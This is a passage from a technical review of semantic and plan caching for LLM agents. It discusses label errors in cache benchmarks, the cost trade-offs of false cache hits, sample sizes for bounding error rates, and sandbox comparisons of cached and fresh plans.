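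Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mark GenCache's hits, and people checked 5% of the responses. In one version, GPT-4.1 also flagged wrong hits so that the cache could delete the programs that produced them. Wrong hits fell from 7.84% to 4.4% on the prompts with varied wording. However, GPT-4.1 was used both to flag hits for deletion and to measure the error rate, so a mistake it made consistently would not show up in the score.

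### Wrong labels at high similarity

Human labels and the labels of large public benchmarks can also be unreliable. In the November 2026 version of their study, Xin and Abouelseoud report checking the labels behind their own results. In their benchmarks, a hit counts as correct if both requests belong to the same group of equivalent questions.

Xin and Abouelseoud took 75 cache hits with a similarity of at least 0.97 that the benchmarks labelled wrong but a language model classified as asking the same question. A person who could not see the labels judged that the stored answer would work unchanged in 66 of them (88%). One pair was "citi double cash credit card login" and "citi double cash login credit card". After allowing for hits that the language model had classified differently, they estimate that 81% to 88% of the supposed errors at this level of similarity were harmless.

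For chatbot prompts at a threshold of 0.97, this correction cuts the overall error rate from 5.2% to about 0.95% and the false-hit rate from about 7% to 1.3%. If the correction also holds at 0.99, the earlier estimate of wrong web-search hits falls from one in eight to about 1.5%. Schroeder and colleagues tested vCache on the same benchmarks, so their error rates at high similarity are probably too high as well.

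The wrong labels had also produced a false finding. Sending matches with similarities between 0.97 and 0.99 to a verifier had seemed to raise the hit rate by up to 5.2 percentage points at the same error rate. With corrected labels, even the best result was a 1.2-point drop in the hit rate, because most of the matches the verifier rejected were good. Xin and Abouelseoud withdrew the finding. Their other comparisons at equal error rates changed by at most about 0.2 points.

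In a sample of 150 matches between 0.80 and 0.97, 23% of those labelled wrong were reusable and 9% of those labelled right were not. The language model agreed with the person on only 71% of these matches, even when the choice was yes or no, so it could not replace human checking for these matches, which were the hardest to judge.

Only one person did the checking, mostly from translations. The results also concern answers to questions rather than plans. Labels for plans could instead make a cache look safer than it is, for example if refunds of $20 and $2,000 were labeled as equivalent.

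### Few tests of consequential actions

Most of the plan caches and program caches described so far were tested on answering questions or looking things up. Chakraborty and colleagues limited their tests of GenCache to reversible actions, such as adding a product to a shopping cart. They also tested it with an agent that diagnoses faults in cloud services. In 3 of 298 incidents (1%), a cache hit led the agent to the wrong troubleshooting document. This did no damage because they had switched off the agent's repairs. With repairs switched on, the agent might have changed a working system.

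A 1% error rate on diagnoses is weak evidence about what would happen if the agent also made repairs. The same wrong match could cause much more damage, or a later step could expose the error before the agent changed anything.

### From an error rate to a decision

The break-even limit given earlier is the saving from a hit divided by the cost of an error. The tests of Agentic Plan Caching on company accounts give a rough figure for the saving. The 200 questions cost $4.03 with no hits, including about five cents for keywords and templates that the agent never reused, and $1.86 with the cache. A 46% hit rate would mean 92 hits, each saving about 2.4 cents.

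If a false hit costs $1 to repair, reuse loses money once more than about 2.4% of hits are wrong. This limit is slightly too high, because an average question cost only about two cents without the cache. Zhang and colleagues also report a hit rate of 46%, but the rate over all 200 questions was probably nearer 55%, which would make the saving per hit about two cents.

In the same test, the cache saved $2.17 and led to 11 more wrong answers, or about 20 cents saved per additional error. If a wrong answer costs the company more than that, the savings alone did not justify using this version of the cache. Some of those errors came from the small planner misusing a suitable template, but they would cost the company just as much.

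The cache also saved about 12 seconds per hit, which could change the decision. If someone is waiting and their time is worth $30 an hour, those seconds add about 10 cents to the value of each hit and raise the limit for a $1 error from 2.4% to about 12%. For an agent that works overnight, the time saved is worth almost nothing.

### How many hits to check

A developer also needs enough evidence that the error rate is below the limit. If the true false-hit rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent hits is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, the developer needs enough error-free hits to bring this chance down to 5%:

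*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

For a limit of 0.1%, *n* is about 3,000. If one checked hit is wrong, the developer needs about 4,700 in total. The LEC method needs fewer, the 1,000 error-free hits mentioned earlier, because its guarantee holds only on average over many samples.

The table uses a saving of 2.4 cents per hit and ignores the user's time.

| Cost of repairing a false hit | Reuse loses money above | Error-free hits needed |
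|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 24% | 11 |
| $1 | 2.4% | About 125 |
| $10 | 0.24% | About 1,250 |
| $100 | 0.024% | About 12,500 |

An agent that handles 50 requests a day with a hit rate of 46% would need about four months to produce 3,000 hits. By then, some of the plans could be stale. When errors would be serious, a small company may never have enough evidence to justify reuse, even if its cache is safe.

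The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but one bad template can produce many errors. In CacheSpec's largest test on financial formulas, 135 hits were wrong, and five formulas accounted for 127 of them. (Many of these errors came from inconsistent rounding or units in the test data, such as decimals in some answers and percentages in others.)

A developer should therefore count templates as well as hits. If 3,000 checked hits are spread evenly over 100 templates, each template has 30. Even if all 30 are correct, the template's false-hit rate could be as high as about 10%. In ordinary traffic, rarely used templates would have fewer than 30 checked hits.

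### Comparing reused and fresh plans

A better test is to run the reused plan and a fresh plan from the same starting point and compare what each one changes. The test needs a sandbox, an isolated copy of the systems the agent works with.

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) describes a sandbox close to this, built to compare models. It contains replicas of the messaging service Slack, the file store Box, the project tracker Linear and Google Calendar. Every run of a task starts with identical data. The software records the data before and after the run and lists everything the agent added, deleted or altered. The agent fails the task if it makes any unexpected change, except in fields that the test ignores, such as timestamps.

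According to *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026), several other agent benchmarks also check final states because different sequences of tool calls can meet the same request. *ClawsBench* (2026) points out that this check also gives the same final state the same score every time, unlike a language-model judge.

A developer could adapt this approach to a plan cache as follows:

1. Take requests that the cache would serve, and make three identical copies of the current data and rules for each one. *Planarian* (2026) notes that an agent's environment includes files, running programs and outside services, so the copies have to cover all of them. The clock should match too, or "yesterday" could mean different days.
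2. Run the stored plan in one copy and a fresh plan in each of the other two.
3. Compare the changes and the replies to the user, ignoring harmless differences such as timestamps.
4. Have a person examine the disagreements and a sample of the agreements.

The second fresh run shows how often two fresh plans disagree with each other, a comparison that AgentReuse's paired test lacked.

When the cached plan and a fresh plan disagree, a person has to check them because the fresh plan may be the wrong one. The best model in Agent-Diff passed only 76% of the tasks, although newer models may do better. The two plans can also agree and both be wrong, for example if both misread "revenue".

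For each hit, the developer can then compare the stored plan with the first fresh plan.

| Stored plan | Fresh plan | Effect of reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Saves planning |
| Wrong | Right | Causes an error |
| Right | Wrong | Prevents an error |
| Wrong | Wrong | Adds no error, though the damage may differ |

Suppose that in 1,000 cache hits, reuse causes 30 errors and prevents 10. The net increase is 20 errors, or 2% of hits. If each error costs $1, the additional errors cost 2 cents per hit, while reuse saves 2.4 cents in planning, so it is barely worthwhile.

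Checking only the final state misses some errors. If an agent shows an employee someone else's salary, no record changes, so the test also has to compare what the agent read and what it told the user. The sandbox has to save outgoing emails and payments, because these effects matter most. It also has to record approvals, or the test can't detect a missing one.

Planning 3,000 requests twice would cost about $120 at two cents a plan. Building the sandbox and paying people to examine disagreements would probably cost much more, so a developer might start with the templates that can do the most damage.

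The developer should draw one set of requests from ordinary traffic, write another close to the limits of each template, and report the results separately. Requests in the second set might have a changed verb, an added condition or an amount just above an approval limit. Weber and Taneja found errors on 2.6% of accepted rewordings and 26% of accepted difficult questions. If one in 20 accepted requests resembled the difficult ones, the combined error rate would be about 3.8%, but a developer can calculate that only if the study reports both figures.
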